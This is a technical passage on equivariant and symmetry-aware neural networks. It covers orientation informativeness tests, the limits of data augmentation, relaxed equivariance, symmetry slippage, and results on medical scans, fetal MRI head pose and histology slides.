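Alignment should not harm a symmetric network if orientation is unrelated to the label. To measure this relation, Lawrence and colleagues use a small equivariant network with random weights to assign each object an orientation, then train an ordinary network to predict the label from that orientation alone. They repeat this on randomly rotated objects and take the ratio of the two results. A ratio of 1 means that the usual orientation does not help predict the label.

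For ModelNet40, orientation alone gave the right category 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. The ratios were between 1.02 and 1.05 for QM9 and 1.03 for QM7b dipoles. Augmentation hurt on ModelNet40, where orientation was informative, and mostly helped on QM9 and QM7b, where orientation was almost uninformative.

To test this explanation, they turned every QM7b molecule so that its dipole lay along the vertical axis, which raised the ratio to 3.5. An ordinary network then has to predict only the dipole's length, and without augmentation its error fell from 100 to 37. The equivariant network still had an error of 41, since turning the training examples has no effect on what it learns. The alignment was designed to favour the ordinary network, yet its lead was only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs.

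The measure gave almost no signal on MNIST, because four orientations cannot separate ten digits. Lawrence and colleagues have not found a ratio above which equivariance stops helping, and ModelNet40 is the only unaltered dataset in their comparison with a clearly raised value. They advise using an equivariant method if the data have no usual orientation, if the network must handle unfamiliar orientations, or if orientation does not predict the label, and being cautious otherwise.

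The network from the orientation test can also filter augmented data, because it estimates how likely each rotated copy is to look like an original. Lawrence and colleagues kept only the rotations with an estimated probability above 0.45. They tried this on 1,000 handwritten digits with all, none or only the 3s, 4s and 5s rotated. In each case, the filtered augmentation came close to the better of full augmentation and no augmentation.

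### Aligned molecules with unaligned parts

The orientation of QM9 molecules is uninformative, which explains why equivariance did no harm, but not why it helped on test molecules aligned in the same way as the training molecules. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the benefit comes from small parts of a molecule, such as a carbon atom with its neighbours, which can occur many times in different orientations even if the whole molecule always has the same one. A network that treats these copies alike learns about all of them at once. The gains from rotation symmetry on upright photographs have a similar explanation, since edges occur at all angles.

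To check whether parts of molecules are less aligned than whole molecules, Lawrence and colleagues cut fragments out of QM9, each made of one atom and the atoms bonded to it, and repeated the orientation test. Accuracy fell from 98.3% for whole molecules to 65.9% for fragments. When they deliberately aligned the fragments, accuracy was 99.8%, so the test can work on structures this simple. In another test, a network had to predict how far a molecule or fragment had been turned. Its typical error was 13.5 degrees for whole molecules and 53.7 degrees for fragments.

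This supports the idea but doesn't prove that unaligned parts cause the gain. Small pieces of ModelNet40 shapes are also less aligned than whole shapes, yet symmetry lowered accuracy on ModelNet40. Test scores were 55.6% for pieces of 10 points, 81.5% for pieces of 100 and 96.6% for all 1,024. If unaligned parts do help there, losing the clue from the whole object's orientation outweighs that benefit.

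### When augmentation hurts a linear model

The earlier proofs for linear regression assumed that inputs have no preferred orientation. Lawrence and colleagues drop this assumption but still assume that the true function is invariant. As long as there are clearly more examples than features, full augmentation still lowers the expected error, and the same formula gives the reduction. But fitting a model without augmentation and then averaging it over the group can now raise the expected error.

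Suppose the symmetry swaps two independent readings with variances 1.95 and 0.05. The second reading hardly varies, so the data determine its weight poorly. This does little harm in the original model, because that weight only multiplies small numbers. Averaging over the swap gives both readings the mean of the two weights, so the error in the second weight also affects the first reading, which varies much more. By the formula of Lawrence and colleagues, the expected excess error becomes about five times as large. If both readings had variance 1, averaging would halve it.

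Augmentation itself can hurt when there are more features than examples, a setting closer to that of large neural networks. The theorem assumes that inputs vary strongly in only a few directions and hardly at all in the others. Each strong direction is an equal mixture of one invariant and one non-invariant feature. Augmentation then gives a higher expected error than ordinary fitting if there are more examples than strong directions but fewer examples than invariant features. This happens because the two features in each strong direction carry the same information. Ordinary fitting can use both, but augmentation makes the non-invariant one useless. Simulations with 100 examples, 500 features (200 of them invariant) and 50 strong directions agreed with the theorem.

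In this setting, augmentation can do harm even if the data are perfectly symmetric. Without a penalty on large weights, the error of the augmented fit grows without limit as the number of invariant features approaches the number of examples.

### Relaxing the constraint

If a symmetry holds only partly, a network can have it only partly too. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of heat spreading through a metal plate. The heat equation has full rotation symmetry, but slight differences in the thickness of a real plate disturb it. The paper calls a function ε-approximately equivariant if

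‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖ ≤ ε

for every transformation g in the group. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary definition.

*Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (2026) describes several ways to build approximately equivariant networks. One adds a small unconstrained path alongside the equivariant layers. Relaxed group convolutions let weights that would normally be equal differ slightly. Other methods keep an ordinary architecture and penalise its equivariance error on randomly chosen transformations.

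Romero and Lohit instead let each layer learn the range of angles over which it is equivariant. A group convolution stores a response for every orientation of its filters. Their version keeps only the orientations between −θ and θ, and training adjusts θ. When the input rotates, some responses leave this range and others enter it, so the output depends on the input's orientation. With θ = 180 degrees, the layer is an ordinary group convolution. On the task with rotated 6s, this network scored 100%, compared with 50% for a network with full symmetry.

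The table shows its accuracy on standard image datasets. Both rotation-symmetric networks use 16 sampled orientations. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network | Rotated MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 97.2% | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| Full rotation symmetry | 99.2% | 86.6% | 51.6% |
| Learned range of angles | 99.2% | 89.1% | 57.3% |

Learning the range did not reduce accuracy on digits with random orientations, and it improved accuracy on upright photographs. The gains were smaller in a deeper network with 8 orientations. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary version reached 91.2% accuracy, the fully symmetric version 90.6% and the relaxed version 92.0%.

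Much of the gain may come from the end of the network. When Romero and Lohit kept full symmetry in the convolutions but replaced the final pooling with a small unconstrained network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 51.6% to 56.3%, most of the way to 57.3%. But in a version that also had mirror symmetry, the same change gave only 1.1 points of the 3.7-point gain. Letting only the classifier use orientation can therefore provide some of the benefit.

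A single range per layer is the same for every input, but a rotated 6 can become a 9, while a 7 is still a 7 at any angle. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (2024) lets the range depend on the input. On a dataset of rotated 6s and 7s, the network learned a range within 90 degrees of upright for 6s and a range covering every angle for 7s. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the method of Romero and Lohit. *RECON* (2025) groups similar objects by their invariant features and learns a separate natural pose for each group, which lets it distinguish 6s from 9s.

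*Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) reports that relaxed networks often need more weights to match simpler networks. In Romero and Lohit's method, however, dropping orientations reduced time and memory by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with full group convolutions.

Relaxing the equivariance constraint can help even when the symmetry is exact. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) points out that unconstrained models sometimes beat equivariant ones on perfectly symmetric tasks, which imperfect symmetry cannot explain. The constraint may instead make training harder, for example by trapping the weights at a poor solution. According to *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026), recent studies have improved training by relaxing the constraint early on and gradually restoring it, so that the finished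 network is exactly equivariant.

### Symmetric inputs

An exactly equivariant network also cannot return an output less symmetric than its input, even if the true function is symmetric and all orientations are equally common. If gx = x, then f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x), so every symmetry of the input is also a symmetry of the output. The ring of sensors with equal readings was an example.

If four identical atoms in an unstable square relax into a rectangle, its long side is equally likely to be horizontal or vertical. A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged but turns one rectangle into the other. An equivariant network that receives only the square therefore can't return either rectangle and has to return another square.

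The output may also be more symmetric than the input, which loses information unnecessarily. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2026) studies when this happens. For example, turning the square with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) by 45 degrees leaves the sum of its corner vectors at zero, so features of order 1 cannot detect the turn. The sums of x², y² and xy over the corners stay at 2, 2 and 0, so features of order 2 cannot detect it either. But the sum of x⁴ falls from 2 to 1, and features of order 4 can represent this difference.

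Lin and colleagues derive a general rule for k identical points spaced evenly around a circle, where k is at least 3. Features of a single order ℓ fully preserve the ring's orientation only if ℓ is at least k and the two numbers are both even or both odd. Otherwise the features lose information in one of three ways, which a triangle illustrates:

- Order 1 gives zero, so all information about orientation disappears.
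- Orders 2 and 4 record the plane of the triangle but not how far it has turned within that plane.
- Order 10 cannot distinguish the triangle from a copy turned by 60 degrees.

Order 3 has none of these faults. Adding layers or features of the same order does not help. Lin and colleagues tested two architectures, with 1 to 4 layers and 1 to 16 features, on rings of 2, 3, 4 and 6 points. As the theory predicted, the features of a ring and its rotated copy always differed either by more than 10⁻³ or by less than 10⁻⁶, which is numerical noise.

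Their remedy is to choose orders that suit the symmetries in the data. They give an algorithm that calculates the least symmetric output a given set of orders allows, and prove that a sufficiently flexible equivariant network can get arbitrarily close to any smooth equivariant function while its outputs have only this minimum symmetry for almost all inputs. They tested this on QM9, which contains many symmetric molecules, by predicting how easily an electric field distorts each molecule's charge. When a network used features of only one order, its error was much higher for molecules whose symmetry forces those features to be zero. For most molecules, the choice of order made little difference.

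No equivariant function can turn the square into a rectangle, so better features would not help. The network would need an additional input that distinguishes the two directions, or a relaxed equivariance constraint.

Additional inputs can also remove symmetries that designers never intended. *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML* (Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein, 2026) describes a network that receives two arrows u and v in the plane and uses only their lengths and dot product. The designer wants invariance to rotations, but reflections also leave these three numbers unchanged. With u = (1, 0), for example, the network cannot distinguish v = (0, 1) from v = (0, −1), so it cannot learn a target that changes sign under reflection. Adding the quantity u₁v₂ − u₂v₁, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, removes the unintended symmetry. Hume and colleagues found unintended symmetries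 in nine areas of current research, and extra inputs designed to remove them improved performance in all nine.

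## Medical scans in unfamiliar positions and sizes

Most patients lie in a scanner in a standard position, tilted by at most about 20 degrees, so the scans in a collection usually have similar orientations. A network trained on such a collection may later receive a scan from outside this range, such as one of a fetus, whose head can point in any direction.

An equivariant architecture behaves consistently across every version of a scan that its built-in transformations can produce, including poses that never occurred in training. Augmentation is reliable only over the range of transformations it samples, and the samples must be close enough together for the network to interpolate between them. Sampling rotations about one axis at 10-degree intervals takes 36 copies of a scan, but sampling all three-dimensional rotations at that spacing takes about 15,000.

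Neither method covers changes outside the symmetry group, such as noise, a new scanner or unfamiliar anatomy. *Equivariant and Denoising CNNs to Decouple Intensity and Spatial Features* (Billot, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) found that equivariant networks for tracking fetal heads were fragile to even slight changes in the distribution of brightness.

### Brain scans outside the augmented range

Diaz, Geiger and McKinley (2023), in *Leveraging SO(3)-steerable convolutions for pose-robust semantic segmentation in 3D medical data*, trained networks to outline seven structures in brain scans and tested them on scans rotated by up to 180 degrees. They used the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and correct regions divided by the sum of their sizes. Two regions of 100 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) each that share 80 have a Dice score of 0.80.

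The equivariant network's scores hardly changed as the scans rotated. An ordinary network trained without augmentation got steadily worse as the angle grew, even below 20 degrees. Training it on rotations of up to 20 degrees helped little, and made it worse on three of the seven structures. Training on rotations of any angle made it nearly as stable as the equivariant network, except on the hippocampus. Augmentation over the full range was therefore nearly enough for this segmentation task, but not for the digits on a sphere.

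On unrotated scans, the equivariant network had an average Dice score of 0.88, and the ordinary network scored 0.89 without augmentation. The ordinary network scored 0.86 with full augmentation and 0.84 when augmentation was limited to rotations of up to 20 degrees. Diaz and colleagues suspect that interpolating the rotated images and labels introduces errors into the training data. With only seven training scans and ten test scans, they could not establish significant differences between the methods.

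Training the equivariant network took 13.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary one, and each epoch took about 30% longer. After training, users can convert its filters into ordinary ones to avoid the tensor products. Its equivariance is only approximate at most angles, as on a pixel grid.

### Finding the head of a moving fetus

Doctors examine the fetal brain with a stack of detailed two-dimensional MRI slices. If the fetus moves between slices, some slices cut the brain at the wrong angle and others leave gaps. One remedy is to take a fast, coarse three-dimensional scan, called a navigator, before each slice. A program then has one second to find the head's position and orientation so the scanner can adjust the next slice.

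Navigator scans are noisy, with voxels 4 to 6 millimetres wide. The previous slice also leaves a dark band across the image, which can hide the eyes. *Equivariant Symmetry-Aware Head Pose Estimation for Fetal MRI* (Muthukrishnan, Gagoski and colleagues, 2025) introduced E(3)-Pose to estimate head pose from these scans. An ordinary segmentation network first outlines the brain, and the centre of the outline gives the position. A network equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections then predicts three directions that turn with the head: left to right, back to front and bottom to top. The whole calculation takes 0.3 seconds.

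The left and right halves of a fetal head look almost the same in a coarse scan, which makes it hard for a reflection-equivariant network to predict an arrow pointing from left to right. If the head were perfectly symmetric, mirroring it would leave the scan unchanged, so the predicted arrow would have to stay the same. But equivariance also requires the arrow to reverse, and only an arrow of length zero equals its own reverse. For a nearly symmetric head, the network would have to rely on faint differences between the two sides.

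E(3)-Pose avoids this by representing the left-right direction as a pseudovector. If M is the matrix of a rotation or reflection, an ordinary arrow v becomes Mv, but a pseudovector becomes

det(M) M v,

where det(M) is 1 for a rotation and −1 for a reflection. Suppose the left-right direction is (1, 0, 0). Mirroring the head reverses it to (−1, 0, 0), and the extra factor of −1 restores (1, 0, 0). The pseudovector can therefore keep its full length even if the head is perfectly symmetric. The other two directions lie in the mirror plane, so ordinary arrows work for them.

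The training loss also does not depend on the sign of the left-right direction. If θ is the angle between the predicted and true directions, the loss for the left-right direction is |sin θ|, which is zero at both 0 and 180 degrees. The loss for each of the other two directions is |sin(θ/2)|, which is zero only at 0. At prediction time, the program chooses the left-right sign that makes the three directions form a rotation rather than a mirror image.

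### Errors on clinical scans

Too few navigator scans exist for training, so Muthukrishnan and colleagues trained separately on two collections of clearer research scans, Research-Fetal (153 volunteers) and dHCP (245 volunteers). They tested on routine scans of 60 fetuses aged 18 to 23 weeks, whose brains have few distinct features, and on 1,210 navigator scans from nine volunteers. The table gives average rotation errors in degrees. The networks that needed pose training learned from Research-Fetal.

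| Method | Approach | Younger fetuses | Navigator scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FireANTs | Aligns the scan with a template | 17.3 | 44.6 |
| EquiTrack | Equivariant network that matches points to a template | 18.9 | 44.7 |
| Fetal-Align | Locates the eyes and brain | 10.3 | 56.2 |
| 3DPose-Net | Ordinary network | 39.2 | 65.0 |
| 6DRep | Ordinary network | 14.1 | 38.8 |
| RbR | Ordinary network | 11.2 | 22.6 |
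| E(3)-Pose | Equivariant network with a pseudovector | 9.1 | 9.4 |

After training on dHCP, whose scans are even clearer, the three ordinary networks had errors of 48 to 52 degrees on the younger fetuses, compared with 12.1 degrees for E(3)-Pose.

Like E(3)-Pose, the ordinary networks trained on heads rotated uniformly at random, with simulated noise, coarser voxels and dark bands. RbR trained for 4,000 epochs on scans from 114 volunteers, so it received more than 450,000 random orientations. The test scans were unfamiliar in image quality and fetal age, so equivariance helped with changes it does not formally cover. A plausible explanation is that an ordinary network learns to recognise each orientation partly from fine details that disappear in poor scans, whereas an equivariant network uses the same features for all orientations.

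Equivariance alone was not enough, since EquiTrack is also equivariant and failed on navigator scans, as did FireANTs. Both methods compare each scan with a template, so dark bands and changes in brightness mislead them. They failed even though their templates came from the same fetus and were already aligned to the correct pose. On clear dHCP scans, such templates helped FireANTs reach an error of only 0.4 degrees.

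### Rotation equivariance and the symmetry of the head

Muthukrishnan and colleagues also removed individual parts of E(3)-Pose and retrained it. The table again gives average rotation errors in degrees.

| Version | Trained on Research-Fetal, tested on navigators | Trained on dHCP, tested on navigators | Trained and tested on dHCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full E(3)-Pose | 9.4 | 13.9 | 7.3 |
| Ordinary arrow instead of pseudovector | 10.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |
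| Ordinary convolutions | 18.0 | 80.2 | 7.5 |
| No simulated dark bands in training | 16.2 | 31.9 | 7.6 |

Ordinary convolutions also lose the guarantee that the pseudovector provides, so the fairest measure of equivariance compares them with the equivariant version that uses an ordinary vector. Equivariance lowered the error on navigators from 18.0 to 10.9 degrees after training on Research-Fetal, and from 80.2 to 20.6 degrees after training on dHCP. The pseudovector then lowered it by another 1.5 and 6.7 degrees, so equivariance accounts for more than 80% of the combined gain in both cases. Ouyang (2026), in the MIT News article *Why teaching AI about symmetry could make prenatal diagnosis more reliable*, emphasises the built-in symmetry of the head, which made the smaller contribution.

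When the test scans resembled the training scans, neither symmetry made much difference. Training with simulated dark bands helped a great deal on navigator scans, so the equivariant network still needed augmentation for image faults unrelated to rotation.

The navigator scans all came from one scanner at one hospital. A large abnormality on one side of the brain would break the assumed mirror symmetry. Muthukrishnan and colleagues have since used E(3)-Pose to position slices in pregnant volunteers, but they have not yet tested whether the resulting images improve diagnosis.

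### Tumours at different sizes

Tumours vary in size, and the same tumour covers more voxels in a finer scan. Wimmer, Golkov and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Equivariant Deep Learning for 3D Data*, built a group convolution that applies each filter at four relative sizes: 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Shrinking the scan by a factor of 0.9 should move each response to the next filter size in the list.

On a grid, rescaling is only approximately a symmetry. Four quarter turns return an image to its starting orientation, but repeated shrinking never brings back the original size. Responses therefore drop off one end of the list of scales, and the network fills the gap at the other by repeating the nearest value. Every transformation in a symmetry group can be undone, but shrinking destroys detail. Averaging neighbouring pairs turns both (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5),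 so no enlargement can recover the original row in both cases. The network reduces interpolation errors by building its filters from smooth functions that are easy to rescale.

Wimmer and colleagues trained the network to separate tumours from healthy tissue in up to 250 brain scans. Without augmentation, its average Dice score was 0.882, with a standard deviation of 0.104. An ordinary network trained on randomly rescaled scans scored 0.846, with a standard deviation of 0.128. The 0.036 difference is much smaller than the variation between patients. Both networks segmented the same patients' scans, so a paired test could show whether the difference is reliable, but the paper doesn't report one.

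The next table compares versions that both trained with augmentation, on test scans shrunk by different factors.

| Size of test scans | Scale-equivariant | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.876 | 0.846 |
| 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.854 |
| 0.8 | 0.877 | 0.848 |
| 0.7 | 0.868 | 0.840 |

The equivariant network scored higher at every size, but the ordinary one was just as stable. The ordinary network's augmentation covered sizes from 0.7 to 1.0, so all of these tests fell within its training range. The equivariant version that scored 0.882 had no augmentation and averaged its responses over the four filter sizes at the end. It lost more accuracy on rescaled scans than the version in the table, which kept only the largest response. Built-in scale symmetry therefore needed augmentation to be robust.

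The equivariant network had the clearest advantage when the training set was small. With 10 or 15 training scans, it scored up to three times as high as the ordinary network.

### Tissue slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue under a microscope, where no direction is up. In *Equi-ViT*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained several networks to identify nine types of colon tissue, without geometric augmentation. A vision transformer whose first layer uses the ring-shaped filters of GMR-Conv was 87.0% accurate on the original images and 86.8% on rotated ones, compared with 88.2% and 83.1% for an ordinary transformer. Another transformer, with steerable filters in its first layer, did worse than the ordinary one on both, at 85.5% and 74.5%. An equivariant first layer can't guarantee equivariance if later layers break it. A small convolutional network with ring-shaped filters throughout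 did best, at 95.6% and 95.2%.

Those tests don't show what augmentation or large-scale pretraining could achieve. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) examined nine large networks pretrained on tissue images, six general image networks and one small equivariant network. They measured how much each network improved with group averaging over the eight rotations and reflections of a square. Averaging should help a pretrained network that still makes many mistakes because of orientation.

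The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Stain colour varies between laboratories, and the colon images came in two versions, with and without colour correction. The last column covers these datasets and a fourth one of colon polyps.

| Networks | 31 tissue classes | Colon, corrected colours | Colon, original colours | Average gain from group averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
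| General, average | 46.4% | 89.1% | 74.3% | 1.28 points |
| Pretrained on tissue, average | 73.8% | 94.0% | 86.9% | 0.30 points |
| Equivariant | 69.6% | 94.3% | 72.6% | 0.00 points |

Orientation caused few of the tissue networks' errors, and most of their small gain came from mirror images rather than rotations. Colour mattered much more than orientation. Rotations had almost no effect on the equivariant network's predictions, but it lost about 22 points without colour correction, compared with about 7 for the tissue networks.

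The table compares the architectures unfairly, because Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of the equivariant network for each task but only a final linear layer for the others. When they trained all the weights of the general networks too, with rotations and reflections as augmentation, those networks averaged 79.9% over the four datasets, compared with 77.2% for the equivariant one. The gain from averaging fell from 1.28 to 0.80 points. The gain did not fall on the polyp dataset, which has only 2,175 training images, so augmentation seems to need more images than that to work.

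The tissue networks gave stable answers without having learned invariant features. Rotating an image changed its features about as much in these networks as in the general ones, but the features lay further from the boundary between the two most likely classes. Among the 31 tissue classes, the rotated copies fell on both sides of this boundary for 9.9% of images with the tissue networks and 33.9% with the general ones. Averaging over rotated copies for only the least certain fifth of images therefore gave the tissue networks about 85% of the gain from doing so for every image.

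Even this gain disappeared when networks classified whole slides, which requires combining hundreds or thousands of small images. In a test on lymph nodes with six pretrained networks, group averaging changed the area under the ROC curve, a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, by at most about 0.003. It changed the prediction for only about one small image in a thousand, too few to affect the slide's result.
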